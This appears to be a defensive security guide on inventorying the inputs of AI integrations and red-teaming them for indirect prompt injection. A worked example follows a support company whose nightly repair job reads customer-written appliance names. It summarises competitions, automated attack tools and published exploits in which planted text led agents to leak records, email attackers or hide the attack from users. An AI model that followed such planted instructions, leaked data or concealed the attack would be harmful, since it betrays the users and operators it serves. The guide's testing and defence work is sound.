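| Network and billing records | Traffic to known AI services; subscriptions and usage charges | Models that a supplier calls from its own servers; free accounts; AI included in a wider licence |
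| Administrator settings in existing software | AI features that a supplier has added or switched on | Features with no visible setting; software that the IT department does not manage |
| Interviews with teams | What people use an assistant for and what sets it off | Tools that people forget, do not think of as AI or would rather not mention |

AI inside software the company already owns is probably the easiest to overlook, because nobody has to buy or install anything. In a preliminary draft of its *Cyber AI Profile* from December 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, warns that embedded AI can make an inventory hard to keep current, especially in systems from another company. Reading suppliers' release notes helps, as does asking each supplier which fields its assistant reads.

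Network records show where data went but not which field the agent read, even when the traffic is sorted correctly. NIST suggests sorting traffic into four groups: internal traffic from people, internal traffic from ordinary programs, internal traffic from AI tools, and all external traffic. It concedes that external traffic is hard to attribute to a person or a bot. SRLabs similarly notes that network monitors record what crossed a boundary but not which tool the agent called. A team that spots traffic to a model provider therefore still has to find the program responsible and look at its inputs.

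The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, asked IT and security staff where unknown agents most often appear. Internal automation and scripts came first at 51%, followed by AI platforms, including custom assistants and plugins, at 47%. Developer-created workflows and software services with built-in automation were each at 40%. A code search might find many of the scripts and developer workflows but would miss most agents inside bought services.

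Interviews work better if the interviewer starts by asking what employees get software to read, summarise or answer for them, because someone who says they don't use AI may still press a "Summarise" button every morning. Employees also need to know that they won't get into trouble for using an unapproved tool, or they may not mention it.

Comparing two lists of integrations gives a rough estimate of how many are on neither list. Suppose a code search finds 20 integrations, a review of service accounts finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The account review found half of what the code search found. If it also found half of all the company's integrations, the company has 30, and five are on neither list. This estimate assumes that the two methods miss integrations independently, which is rarely true. Both would miss an assistant inside bought software, for example, so the real total is likely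 to be higher.

### What to record for each input

A record with nine entries covers what a tester needs to know about an input:

- Source: the system and the exact field, such as the subject line of a support case.
- Who can write to it: whoever can choose the words, even if another system passes them on.
- Whether the text reaches the model unchanged: any software that shortens, filters or rewrites it on the way. "Unknown" is a perfectly good entry until someone has tested it.
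- Trigger: the particular request or scheduled job.
- Whose permissions apply: the user's, a service account's or the agent's own.
- Possible actions: everything those permissions allow, including actions the feature never uses.
- Outbound paths: every one the integration has, including records it writes that outsiders can read.
- Owner: a named person who can change the integration or switch it off.
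- Date last checked: when someone last confirmed the record, with the model version and whether they relied on documents, settings or a test.

For the permissions entry, the team should look up what the agent's account is actually permitted to do, because the account's name may be a poor guide. In a survey covered by Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, most respondents said that agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for a person or another system.

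The memory an assistant keeps between sessions may not look like an input, but it is one, and it needs its own record in the inventory. Companies have already tried to exploit this memory, as Intrinsec describes. Microsoft found more than 50 prompts, from 31 companies, hidden behind "Summarize with AI" links and buttons on websites. The prompts were meant to make the visitor's assistant remember a company as a trusted source or recommend it first.

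If an integration reads another agent's output, that output also needs a record in the inventory, as Tenet's attack through Sentry's Seer showed. The people who can write to that output include everyone who can write to anything the other agent reads.

### A support assistant with six inputs

Suppose a company sells washing machines that connect to a phone app. Its support assistant answers questions in the website's chat, summarises tickets for employees, and reads the machines' fault reports every night to book repairs.

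These are the entries on how text gets in:

| Source | Who can write to it | Does the text reach the model unchanged? | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat message | Anyone who visits the website | Yes, up to 2,000 characters | The visitor sends it |
| Support email | Anyone with the address | Yes, without its formatting | An employee asks for a ticket summary |
| Name of an attached file | Anyone with the address | Cut to 80 characters | An employee asks for a ticket summary |
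| Appliance name in the fault log | The machine's owner, in the app | Unknown | The nightly repair job |
| Help article | Support staff | Yes | A chat question or ticket summary that needs it |
| Stock level | Warehouse software | Yes, but it can only be a number | A chat question or ticket summary that needs it |

The other entries describe what the text could do once the model has read it:

| Source | Whose permissions apply | Possible actions | Outbound paths | Owner | Last checked |
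|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat message | A restricted chat account's | Read help articles, stock levels and the visitor's own order | The reply to the visitor | Web manager | 2 September 2026, by test |
| Support email | The employee's | Read all tickets and draft a reply | The reply, if the employee sends it | Support manager | 2 September 2026, from settings |
| Name of an attached file | The employee's | Read all tickets and draft a reply | The reply, if the employee sends it | Support manager | 2 September 2026, from settings |
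| Appliance name in the fault log | A service account's | Read all customer records, book repairs and send email | Email to any address, with no review | None since the developer left | Never |
| Help article | The chat account's or the employee's | Same as for a chat message or support email | Same as for a chat message or support email | Support manager | 10 June 2026, from documents |
| Stock level | The chat account's or the employee's | Same as for a chat message or support email | Same as for a chat message or support email | Warehouse manager | 10 June 2026, from documents |

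Appliance owners can put text into the fault log, though it looks like the most internal of these sources. Machines write the log and only engineers open it, but each entry includes the appliance's name, which the owner chooses in the app. Most people will type something like "Kitchen washer", but the app also accepts a sentence. The nightly job only has to email four repair firms, yet its account can email anyone, and no employee reads the messages before they go out.

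### Ranking the inputs for testing

The company could give each input a score for outsider access, authority and outbound path, then multiply the three.

| Score | Outsider access | Authority | Outbound path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody can write free text | – | – |
| 1 | Employees only | Read public information or the writer's own records | Only employees see the output |
| 2 | Customers or suppliers with an account | Read other people's records | Output leaves if a person approves it |
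| 3 | Anyone | Also change records or act outside the conversation | Output leaves automatically |

David C suggests judging the impact of prompt injection by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the assistant's tools. The company should therefore score the nightly job's authority by what its account can do, even though its prompt covers only repair bookings.

| Source | Outsider access | Authority | Outbound path | Product |
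|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliance name in the fault log | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Support email | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Name of an attached file | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Chat message | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Help article | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Stock level | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Help articles and stock levels can enter both the chat and the ticket summaries. They are scored here for ticket summaries, where the product for the articles is higher. Emails and file names tie, but an email can hold a longer instruction, so the company might test emails first.

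The chat, which most people would think of as the company's AI, ranks fourth because the chat account has access to very little, although anyone can write to the chat. The appliance name ranks first, even though fewer people can write to it.

Multiplying the scores makes sense because an attack needs every part of the chain. Adding them would give stock levels four points, only one fewer than help articles, even though nobody can write text there. The fault log would still come first with eight points.

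The products should only set the order of testing. A score of 18 does not mean that an attack is twice as likely or harmful as one with a score of nine. The outbound score matters less if the company is worried about damage rather than theft, since a false repair booking does harm without any data leaving. Without that score, the appliance name, support emails and file names tie at six.

A score of zero is also only valid if the inventory record is correct. If the warehouse software lets suppliers add a comment to the stock level and the assistant reads the comment, the input needs a new score. Occasionally checking low-ranked inputs would catch this kind of mistake.

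### What official and professional guidance asks for

Official guidance supports making an inventory, but it pays more attention to systems and agents than to the text they read.

NIST's draft profile comes closest to a full list of what an inventory should include: AI models, the interfaces to them, keys, agents and data, along with their integrations and permissions. The list appears under "Defend", which covers using AI for cyber defence. Under "Secure", which covers protecting AI systems, NIST says that standard practices apply and adds its warning about embedded AI. A company that consulted only "Secure" could miss the more useful list.

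NIST also asks for maps of data flows, including the paths of requests to a model. These maps would help a team trace inputs and outbound paths. The draft's asset-management entries cover the origin of data, mainly because poisoned or unsuitable training data can harm a model, but they do not cover who can write to each source.

The draft may change. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) mentions more than 1,400 comments on the draft, and NIST planned to follow it with an initial public draft in 2026. Another NIST discussion paper lists access control and monitoring among the issues the profile will cover for AI agents.

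The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from other software. According to *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the code calls for a comprehensive inventory of assets, including how they depend on and connect to each other. This applies to organisations that operate AI systems as well as to developers, so a company can't leave the inventory to its supplier.

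The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also helped write the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), with agencies from the United States, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance recommends that an organisation keep a trusted registry of agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any unlisted agent or key. This would make the inventory much harder to ignore, because an unlisted agent would stop working and its owner would have to come forward. A company with a poor inventory might first log unlisted agents for a few weeks, since blocking them immediately could break something important.

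The agencies recommend keeping a second registry, for components from other companies, and putting security controls wherever information enters or leaves the system. To know where to put those controls, a company would need something like a record for each input, which the agencies do not describe.

IANS, which advises security teams, calls for the input record most directly. After Tenet's ghostjacking talk, it recommended mapping every external source that can feed an agent and restricting what the agent may do with text from those sources. Such a map would be close to the record for the washing-machine company, but IANS does not ask whether the text reaches the model unchanged or when someone last checked.

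Two catalogues help with a later step, which is deciding what could go wrong at each input. OWASP, a community that publishes guidance on software security, puts prompt injection first in its list of risks for language-model applications. MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Intrinsec's mappings, based on version 5.4.0 of ATLAS, include techniques that match parts of the record:

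| Part of the record | ATLAS technique |
|---|---|
| Source and who can write to it | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application |
| Possible actions | AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| Outbound paths | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |

Using these names makes it easier to compare findings with published cases. But a catalogue won't show that customers choose the names in the washing-machine company's fault log.

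The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that OWASP's 2025 list and ATLAS focus on language models and may not fully cover attacks on agents. This warning seems too harsh on ATLAS, since the version Intrinsec uses already includes several techniques for agents. OWASP has also published a separate list for agents, which the agencies recommend as further reading.

### How many organisations know what they have

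Surveys suggest that many organisations do not know about all their agents. The best-known figure comes from a Cloud Security Alliance survey, in which 82% of enterprises had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year and 41% had done so more than once. The Alliance headed its announcement with the claim that 82% "have unknown AI agents in their environments", but some of these organisations may now have a complete list because they found the missing agents. Some of the 18% that found nothing may not have looked.

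The Alliance surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Token Security, which sells software for discovering and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

In the same survey, 68% reported high confidence that they could see their agents. If the percentages cover the same respondents, at least 50% must have been highly confident and also found an unknown agent, because 68% and 82% add up to 150%. Their confidence may have been justified, since finding an agent could be a good reason for it, but a manager's confidence is weak evidence that an inventory is complete.

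Okta, which sells software for managing logins and access, surveyed more than 300 chief information security officers and other security executives for *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026). Fewer than half of the security officers were confident that they knew where their agents were, what those agents could access or what they were authorised to do. This is lower than the Alliance's 68%, perhaps because the questions differed, since it is easier to claim good visibility in general than to know what each agent can access.

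The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), a survey report commissioned by Zenity, offers one explanation for the gaps. Most organisations use several agent platforms, and departments such as IT, engineering and customer service each run their own agents, so no one department would be able to list them all.

All three sponsors sell products that address the problem they asked about. The figures also measure confidence and past discoveries, not the share of organisations that keep a written inventory. Records of inputs are probably rarer than lists of agents, because it is easier to know where an agent runs than who can write to everything it reads.

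### When to update the inventory

A small change can greatly alter the ranking. If the washing-machine company let its chat assistant issue refunds, the chat's authority score would rise from 1 to 3 and the product of its scores from 9 to 27. It would move from fourth place to first, even with the same chat box and filter.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar danger in an invented example. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access and reviews its permissions only when it goes live. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker who compromises a minor tool can then use the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The agencies recommend logging changes to permissions and regularly checking whether an agent has gained access it should not have.

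Several kinds of change should therefore prompt an update:

- A new connector or MCP server adds inputs, and perhaps outbound paths.
- A new permission or tool changes the authority of every input that the model reads while it has that access.
- A new form field, or a longer limit on an old one, changes what outsiders can write.
- A new memory feature lets text affect later sessions.
- A new model or version can change how the assistant responds to the same text. SRLabs repeats its model evaluations after either change.
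- A new trigger, such as a scheduled job, can make the model read old records with different permissions.

The company can build these updates into work it already does. The form engineers use to request a new permission could include a field for the integration that will use it, and the purchasing team could ask suppliers to announce new AI features before switching them on. Suppliers sometimes change a product without notice, so each record also needs a date for its next check, with earlier dates for inputs ranked near the top.

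Someone must also update the inventory when an agent is no longer needed. Only 21% of respondents to the Token-sponsored survey had a formal process for retiring agents, and the Cloud Security Alliance warns that old agents often keep their permissions and credentials. At the washing-machine company, the developer who built the nightly job has left, and the job could keep running for years after the company finds another way to book repairs. Before deleting its entry, the company would need to stop the job, close its service account and revoke any keys it used.

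## Designing, running and scoring the tests

The washing-machine company should first test the appliance name that customers enter in the phone app, which a nightly repair job later reads in the fault log. To find out whether a customer could use that name to steal other people's records, the company has to put test text in it and see what the job does.

### Agreeing the scope

The testers need someone who can approve the test and switch the job off. The job has no owner, so a manager has to take it over before testing starts. The manager and the testers then agree in writing on the accounts and fields they will use, the dates, the number of runs and who can stop the test.

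Testers name the specific harm they are testing for, so that every run has a yes-or-no answer. For example, they ask "Can a customer make the job email another customer's address to an outsider?" rather than "Is the job vulnerable?", which is too vague to score.

The company can permit testing only on its own systems. The job emails four repair firms, so those firms must either agree to take part or receive nothing from the test. The suppliers of the model and the cloud service may also have rules on security testing. Written permission avoids doubts about consent like those surrounding Tenet's Sentry work.

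### Setting up a safe copy

Testers can do most of the work on a copy of the integration, with four precautions:

- Test accounts: the tester registers in the app as a new customer. The copied job runs under its own service account, which has the same kinds of permission as the real one but reaches only test data.
- Dummy data: the copy holds made-up customers, each with a unique code in the address, so a leaked message shows which records it came from.
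- Intercepted actions: software between the job and the email system records each message and reports it as sent, but sends nothing. If it returned an error instead, the agent might try another route, which would change the test.
- A removal list: the tester notes each planted text and everywhere it could spread, including backups, search indexes, summaries and the assistant's memory.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 post by CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, describes a similar arrangement. CAISI tested whether planted text could make an agent download and run an untrusted program. It gave the agent a command line inside an isolated container that stood in for the user's computer, so the agent could run the program without endangering a real computer.

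A copy may differ from the live system in ways nobody has noticed. The tester can check for such differences by planting a marker in both. The marker contains no instruction, so the risk to the live job is very small.

### Planting the canary and following it

The test of the appliance name has seven steps:

1. The tester opens the app as a customer and adds a made-up code to the appliance's name. Editing the database directly would be quicker, but it would skip any length limit or character check in the app.
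2. The tester triggers a fault on a test machine and compares the name in the fault log with the original, character by character. The log may have shortened it, removed punctuation or changed the capitals.
3. The job runs on its normal schedule, with its normal prompt.
4. The tester searches the finished prompt for the code.
5. The tester replaces the code with a harmless instruction, such as a request to put a certain word in the booking note, and runs the job again.
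6. The tester replaces that with an instruction to cause the agreed harm, using only dummy records.
7. After the last run, the tester removes every planted text, runs the job once more and checks that no canary appears.

The second step would resolve the inventory entry marked "Unknown". If the log keeps only 120 characters, every later instruction has to fit within that limit or be split across several appliance names that the job reads together, as in Zenity's attack on Einstein.

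If the assistant only responds to questions, the third step needs a set of ordinary requests. People who use the assistant at work should write them before they know what the tester planted. Otherwise they may write questions that suit the attack, which was a weakness of Noma's ForcedLeak demonstration.

The harmless instruction cannot replace the sixth step, because a model may add an odd word to a note but refuse to send out an address. CAISI tested five attack goals on an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The agent often ran a malicious script, but it seldom completed an attack that emailed out the user's largest files, deleted them and demanded a ransom. The average success rate across the five goals was 57%, which does not describe either of these two attacks well.

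For each run, the tester should record the planted text, the version of it that the system stored, the request, the model version, the system prompt, the settings, every tool call and any warning. The tester should also let each run finish, because a model may act on the planted text late. *Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026), a study of planted text in simulated agents, found that one model sometimes completed the user's whole task before carrying out the attacker's, up to 12 steps after reading the text.

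### Scoring four stages

A single pass or fail hides where an attack stopped. It is better to answer four questions about each run.

| Stage | Where to look | Example from the nightly job |
|---|---|---|
| Did the text reach the model? | The finished prompt, or the answer to a direct question about the field | The prompt contains the appliance name |
| Did the output change? | The same run with an ordinary appliance name | The booking note contains the word that the planted text asked for |
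| Did the model attempt an action? | The list of tool calls | The job tries to email an outside address |
| Did data leave, or did a system change? | The receiving end, such as a mailbox or database | A dummy customer's address arrives outside |

The comparison in the second row is necessary because a canary can appear in the output even when the model has not followed the injected instruction. For example, the job might write "Customer reports a fault on" and then copy the full appliance name, which includes the canary.

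Intercepted emails can prove the third stage but not the fourth, because another control might have stopped them later. To test the fourth stage, the tester can let messages with dummy data go to an outside mailbox the company owns.

The four answers do not always follow in order. For example, the third can be yes when the second is no, because an agent can send out a secret and still give the user a normal reply. In one of Wang's tests, the agent emailed the requested report to a supervisor and then sent another to the attacker. Someone who checked only that the supervisor had received the report would have recorded a success for the agent. Wang found that compromised runs with GPT-4o-mini sent 1.26 reports on average, compared with 0.57 in clean runs, so counting outgoing messages is an easy way to spot runs that may be compromised.

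Wang used a version of stage scoring in 950 runs with five models, including at least 256 control runs with no attack. Each planted text contained a random code, and software looked for that code in every tool call. In one set-up, one agent read a poisoned web page and saved a summary, then a second agent read the summary and sent a report. With GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek Chat, the code reached the outgoing report in all eight runs for each model. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, the code never entered the saved summary in 40 runs.

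The stages show that the Claude summaries left out the attack, so the second agent never had to resist it. If the company later let the second agent read web pages itself, the earlier result would be weak evidence that it could resist an attack.

Wang counted an attack as successful when the code appeared in any outgoing message. An agent that quoted the planted text to warn its supervisor could therefore count as compromised. A tester can avoid this by checking the recipient as well as the code.

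### How many attempts are enough

An attacker who fails once can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For an attack that works 1% of the time, 200 attempts give 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%.

The same formula tells testers how many runs they need. To have a 95% chance of seeing a 1% flaw at least once, they need 0.99^n to fall to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, which is about 298. (The exact answer is slightly above 298, so the table rounds up to 299.)

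| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 10 attempts | Chance of a success in 200 attempts | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 5% | 40% | Almost 100% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 87% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 18% | 2,995 |

Dividing three by an attack's success rate gives the approximate number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. A team that sees no successes in 20 runs has not ruled out an attack that works 1% of the time, because 20 runs would miss it about 82% of the time.

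A 1% flaw matters more when an attacker gets more attempts. The repair job runs once a night, so a customer with one machine would need 200 nights for 200 attempts, unless they could register more machines. A public chat might allow 200 attempts in an hour.

### When attempts are not independent

Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can be badly wrong. When CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas the formula predicts nearly 100%. The gap arises because the average combines goals the agent pursued nearly every time with goals it hardly ever pursued, and repeating an attack does little to raise the success rate for the latter. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show the same pattern, with the success rate rising from 17.8% to only 78.6% over 200 attempts.

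Running many wordings of an attack once each can be more likely to find a success than running one wording many times. Suppose one wording in ten works half the time and the other nine never work. A randomly chosen wording then has a 5% chance of success on its first run. If the tester picks one wording and runs it 200 times, the chance of seeing a success is about 10%, because nine in ten wordings never work. With 200 different wordings, run once each, success is almost certain.

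Testers should spread their runs over many attack wordings. With a budget of 300 runs, they could try 30 wordings ten times each to see which ones work and how reliably.

Attempts can influence each other in other ways. An attacker who learns from each refusal will succeed more often than the formula predicts, while one whose account gets blocked after five tries will succeed less often. An assistant with a memory may carry text from one run into the next, so each run needs a fresh session unless the tester is studying memory.

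### What the public competition measured

In a competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026, participants attacked models from nine developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models had aliases that hid which was which. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 used business and household tools, 15 involved coding and eight had the model operate a graphical interface. The attack success rate was 4.82% for tools, 3.13% for graphical interfaces and 2.51% for coding.

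For most attacks, a program checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool call, and a language model scored the agent's reply to the user from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it hid the attack. An attack had to score above 7 on every criterion to count as successful.

This strict definition makes the headline rates lower than the rates of harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its headline rate was 8.5% because in nearly half of those attempts the reply did not meet the judge's criteria. A company worried about deleted records would care about the 16%, because the records are gone whether or not the reply discloses the deletion.

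Claude Opus 4.5's attack success rate of 0.5% came from about 12,000 attempts. If those attempts had been independent and evenly spread over the 37 scenarios in the final results, about 30 scenarios should have had at least one success, but only 13 did. Opus was therefore much easier to attack in some scenarios than in others, and a company would want to know which ones its own integration resembles.

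Dziemian and colleagues then replayed a selection of 2,679 successful attacks against all the models and two additional ones.

| Model | Success rate in the competition | Success rate of replayed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Kimi K2 with reasoning switched on | 4.8% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not in the competition | 16% |

The replay rates are higher because every attack in the set had already worked on at least one model. Some attacks still failed when the researchers replayed them against a model on which those attacks had succeeded. In the competition, each attack ran only once, so a success may have been partly luck. A red team that finds a working attack should rerun it several times before reporting how often it works.

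The organisers also asked vendors to switch off their filters, and most models ran without extended reasoning. The results therefore describe the models, and a finished product might do better or worse. Gray Swan, which runs the competition, has held several more rounds in 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, a company that releases open-weight models.

### How automated testers search

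A person can think of perhaps a few dozen requests that might retrieve a planted text. He, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *PI-Hunter*, automate this part of the work. The researchers, most of them at Google, published their tool in June. Most automated red-teaming tools try to write a better attack. PI-Hunter assumes that planted text is already somewhere in the agent's sources, and searches for ordinary requests that bring it out:

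1. PI-Hunter lists the agent's tools and picks out those that read outside text, such as email or web search.
2. A language model writes an ordinary request for each suspicious source, often asking the agent to quote or compare what it finds.
3. The agent carries out the requests, and a second model checks every step for signs of planted instructions.
4. PI-Hunter rewrites the requests using those results, for example by asking for older emails or a fuller summary.
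5. Once it finds a planted text, it temporarily blocks that text or source, so that the search moves on to others.

He and colleagues tested it mainly on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, which CAISI had also used. They compared PI-Hunter with an AI agent that searched freely. These results are for the strongest planted texts they used:

| Model in the tested agent | Defence | Poisoned sources found by the free search | Poisoned sources found by PI-Hunter |
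|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | 26% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 52% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | None | 56% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 35% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard, a filter | 15% | 30% |

Much of the gain came from writing separate requests for each source. In the undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro agent, PI-Hunter found 19% of the poisoned sources with general requests about the agent's line of work and 48% with separate requests for each source. This supports testing from an inventory of inputs, since a tester cannot write a request for a source that is not on the list.

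PI-Hunter still missed between a sixth and a half of the poisoned sources in undefended agents. With the first three models in the table, about one in five of the sources it reported were clean, so a person has to check its findings. The 30% under PIGuard is harder to interpret, because the remaining 70% may include both texts that PI-Hunter missed and texts that the filter kept from having any effect. Scoring the stages separately would help distinguish the two.

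He and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the tool on live systems and that it does not propose permanent fixes. The tool also does not establish whether an outsider could have planted the text. A security team could combine the two methods by placing canaries through the routes available to outsiders, then using a tool like PI-Hunter to search for requests that retrieve them.

*Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) describes TrajRed, a tool that automates the attacker's side. TrajRed breaks a harmful goal into the tool calls it requires, scores each attack by how many of those calls the agent made, and uses the score to write the next attack. An attack that made the agent look up a bank account but not pay into it scores higher than one the agent ignored. On AgentDojo's messaging tasks, TrajRed succeeded in 77.1% of cases, compared with 58.3%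 for the best of the other automated tools. It needs the harmful goal and the steps towards it in advance, so it will not discover a kind of harm that nobody thought of.

An attack that rarely works can still succeed if the attacker keeps trying. Reflection commissioned Gray Swan to run its automated attacker, Shade, against Reflection's model Beam on 85 coding and personal-assistant tasks, with up to 200 attempts at each. Reflection reports that attempts with planted text rarely succeeded, but that Shade found at least one working attack for most tasks. Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models, so Shade might do better or worse against other models for reasons unrelated to their security.

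### Why fixed attack texts go stale

A saved list of attack texts is easy to rerun, but its results become less informative over time. Vendors train new models to resist published attacks, and some block the exact text, as Sentry did with Tenet's. CAISI found that the strongest attack supplied with AgentDojo succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the testers had not used while writing it. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other simulated workplaces.

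An attacker with inside knowledge can tailor the text further. *ContextLure* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker who has read an earlier, harmless conversation between the user and the agent and mentions a real detail from it in the planted text. This raised the overall success rate on AgentDojo from 20.3% for the standard attack to 33.8%. (The abstract gives 67.4%, but the main results table gives that number as the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.) Few outsiders can read such conversations, although a colleague or a compromised plugin might. The company should therefore decide how much its imagined attacker knows before it chooses the attack texts.

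The model used to develop the attack texts also matters. In Dziemian and colleagues' replays, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus. A team that develops its attacks on a cheap model could find that they all fail on the model the integration uses and wrongly conclude that the integration is safe.

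A team needs a fixed set of attack texts to compare versions of an integration, because then a change in the results cannot come from a change in the attack. It also needs fresh texts to find new flaws.

### What should prompt a retest

A change of model, prompt or connector can each make an old result invalid.

Changing the model can change how many attacks succeed. Upgrading from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro cut the share of replayed attacks that the model followed from 45% to 16%, but a company that switches to a cheaper model may see that share rise.

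A few sentences in the prompt can matter just as much. Reflection ran the same planted message against 11 models, with and without a short policy that told the agent to treat tool results as data and ignore instructions in them. On Reflection's version of AgentDojo, adding the policy cut the attack success rate from 43.4% to 1.1% for Inkling and from 32.5% to 5.2% for GPT-OSS-120B. Someone who later shortened the prompt to save money could remove this protection without noticing. These results come from one fixed message, and Reflection warns that they do not measure resistance to an attacker who adapts.

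Connectors matter because a model may treat the same kind of text differently depending on how it arrives. Wang found that DeepSeek Chat carried out the attack in none of 24 runs when the text was in the agent's stored memory, but in all eight runs when a tool returned it. Wang reduced the randomness of the models' answers as far as possible, so repeated runs probably agreed more than they would in normal use, but the difference is still too large to ignore. A company that tested only the memory, then connected a new tool, would have missed this vulnerability.

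Defences can fail in the same way. None of the defences Wang tried stopped the attacks on GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek Chat that came through web pages and tool results. Wang argues that each defence covered a different channel from the one the attack used, for example by checking outgoing requests when the attack was in an incoming result. This explanation is only partly convincing, because one filter scanned what the agents saved to memory and still failed to recognise the attack in the two-agent test, which passed through that step.

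### Turning a result into a fix

Suppose the washing-machine company runs its final test 60 times, using several wordings, and lets the emails reach an outside mailbox it controls. It then restricts the email system so that the job can email only the four repair firms, and repeats the 60 runs.

| Stage | Runs before the fix | Runs after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| The text reached the model | 60 | 60 |
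| The output changed | 21 | 20 |
| The model attempted to email an outsider | 9 | 8 |
| A dummy address left | 9 | 0 |

The model is about as easy to manipulate as before, but the theft no longer works. The second and third rows show that planted text could still produce a false booking note or a false repair. A single score for the whole attack would fall from 15% to zero, and a manager might wrongly conclude that the model had become safe.

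The job reads every customer record but needs only those of customers whose machines have a fault, so the company can also limit the job's access to those records. The company can require a person's approval for changes the job rarely makes, such as cancelling a repair.

These fixes restrict the software around the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) notes that research on agents has converged on this approach since 2024, rather than training the model to refuse. AI News recommends giving an agent separate permissions to read, write and run programs. It also suggests having a small model with no other permissions read web pages and pass on a plain summary. That model could not do damage itself, but it needs its own test because its summary could pass on an attack. In Wang's results, Claude's summaries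 left the attack out, while GPT-4o-mini's included it every time.

Testers need to search widely for outbound paths, because blocking email leaves the others open. Help Net Security's *AI agents can leak company data through simple web searches* covers research by Smart Labs AI and the University of Augsburg on one such path. If the repair job could look up spare parts online, the company would have to test those searches too.

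A retest should use the same text, route, trigger and settings, so that only the fix has changed. The number of runs needed depends on the earlier success rate. The attack on the repair job worked in 15% of runs, so 19 independent runs without a success would give 95% confidence that the rate has fallen below 15%, but would not rule out a rate of 5%.

The team can test a fixed rule, such as a ban on emailing outside addresses, more reliably without the model. A tester signs in with the job's service account and tries to email an outside address directly. If the email system blocks the message, it should also block the model's attempts, whatever planted text prompted them. The tester should also try unusual ways of writing the address, since Noma got past Grafana's image check with an oddly written one.

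The team also has to check that the job still works, because an agent that does nothing will pass every security test. Reflection found that Nemotron 3 Ultra had a fairly low attack success rate but completed only 21.7% of ordinary tasks in one of the two test sets. At the washing-machine company, the testers would add a few real faults to each retest and confirm that the right repair firm receives the right booking. They would then record the date, model version and result in the inventory, and remove the planted names from the app and the fault log.

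## Who finds these flaws, and why it is often outsiders

In the example above, the washing-machine company tests its own repair job. But security companies found most of the published flaws in AI integrations in other companies' products, reported them to the vendors and later wrote about them.

| Flaw | Finder | Finder's business | Who fixed it | Time from report to fix, or date of fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
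| Gemini Cloud Assist logs | Tenable | Security company | Google | 76 days |
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Aim Labs | Research arm of a security company | Microsoft | About four months from discovery |
| Support cases in Einstein | Zenity Labs | Research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents | Salesforce | July 2025, according to Salesforce |
| ForcedLeak in Agentforce | Noma Security | Security company | Salesforce | 42 days |
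| Image labels in Ask Gordon | Noma Security | Security company | Docker | November 2025 |
| Reprompt in Copilot Personal | Varonis | Data-security company | Microsoft | January 2026 |
| Calendar invitations in Gemini | Miggo | Security company | Google | By 19 January 2026 |
| Links in Rovo | loacker; Varonis | Individual researcher; data-security company | Atlassian | 246 days from loacker's report |
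| Uploaded files in Rovo | PromptArmor | Security company | No confirmed fix | Still open after 77 days |
| Claude Code's GitHub workflow | Elad Meged of Novee | Security company | Anthropic | Three patches in turn |
| Fake errors in Sentry | Tenet Security | Company that sells protection for AI agents | Nobody; Sentry blocked one string | Sentry declined to fix the root cause |

The outsiders who find these flaws also include university researchers and other vendors. Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University made three coding agents leak secrets, and Microsoft reported a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code workflow. But none of these accounts credits a company that merely used the product with finding the flaw.

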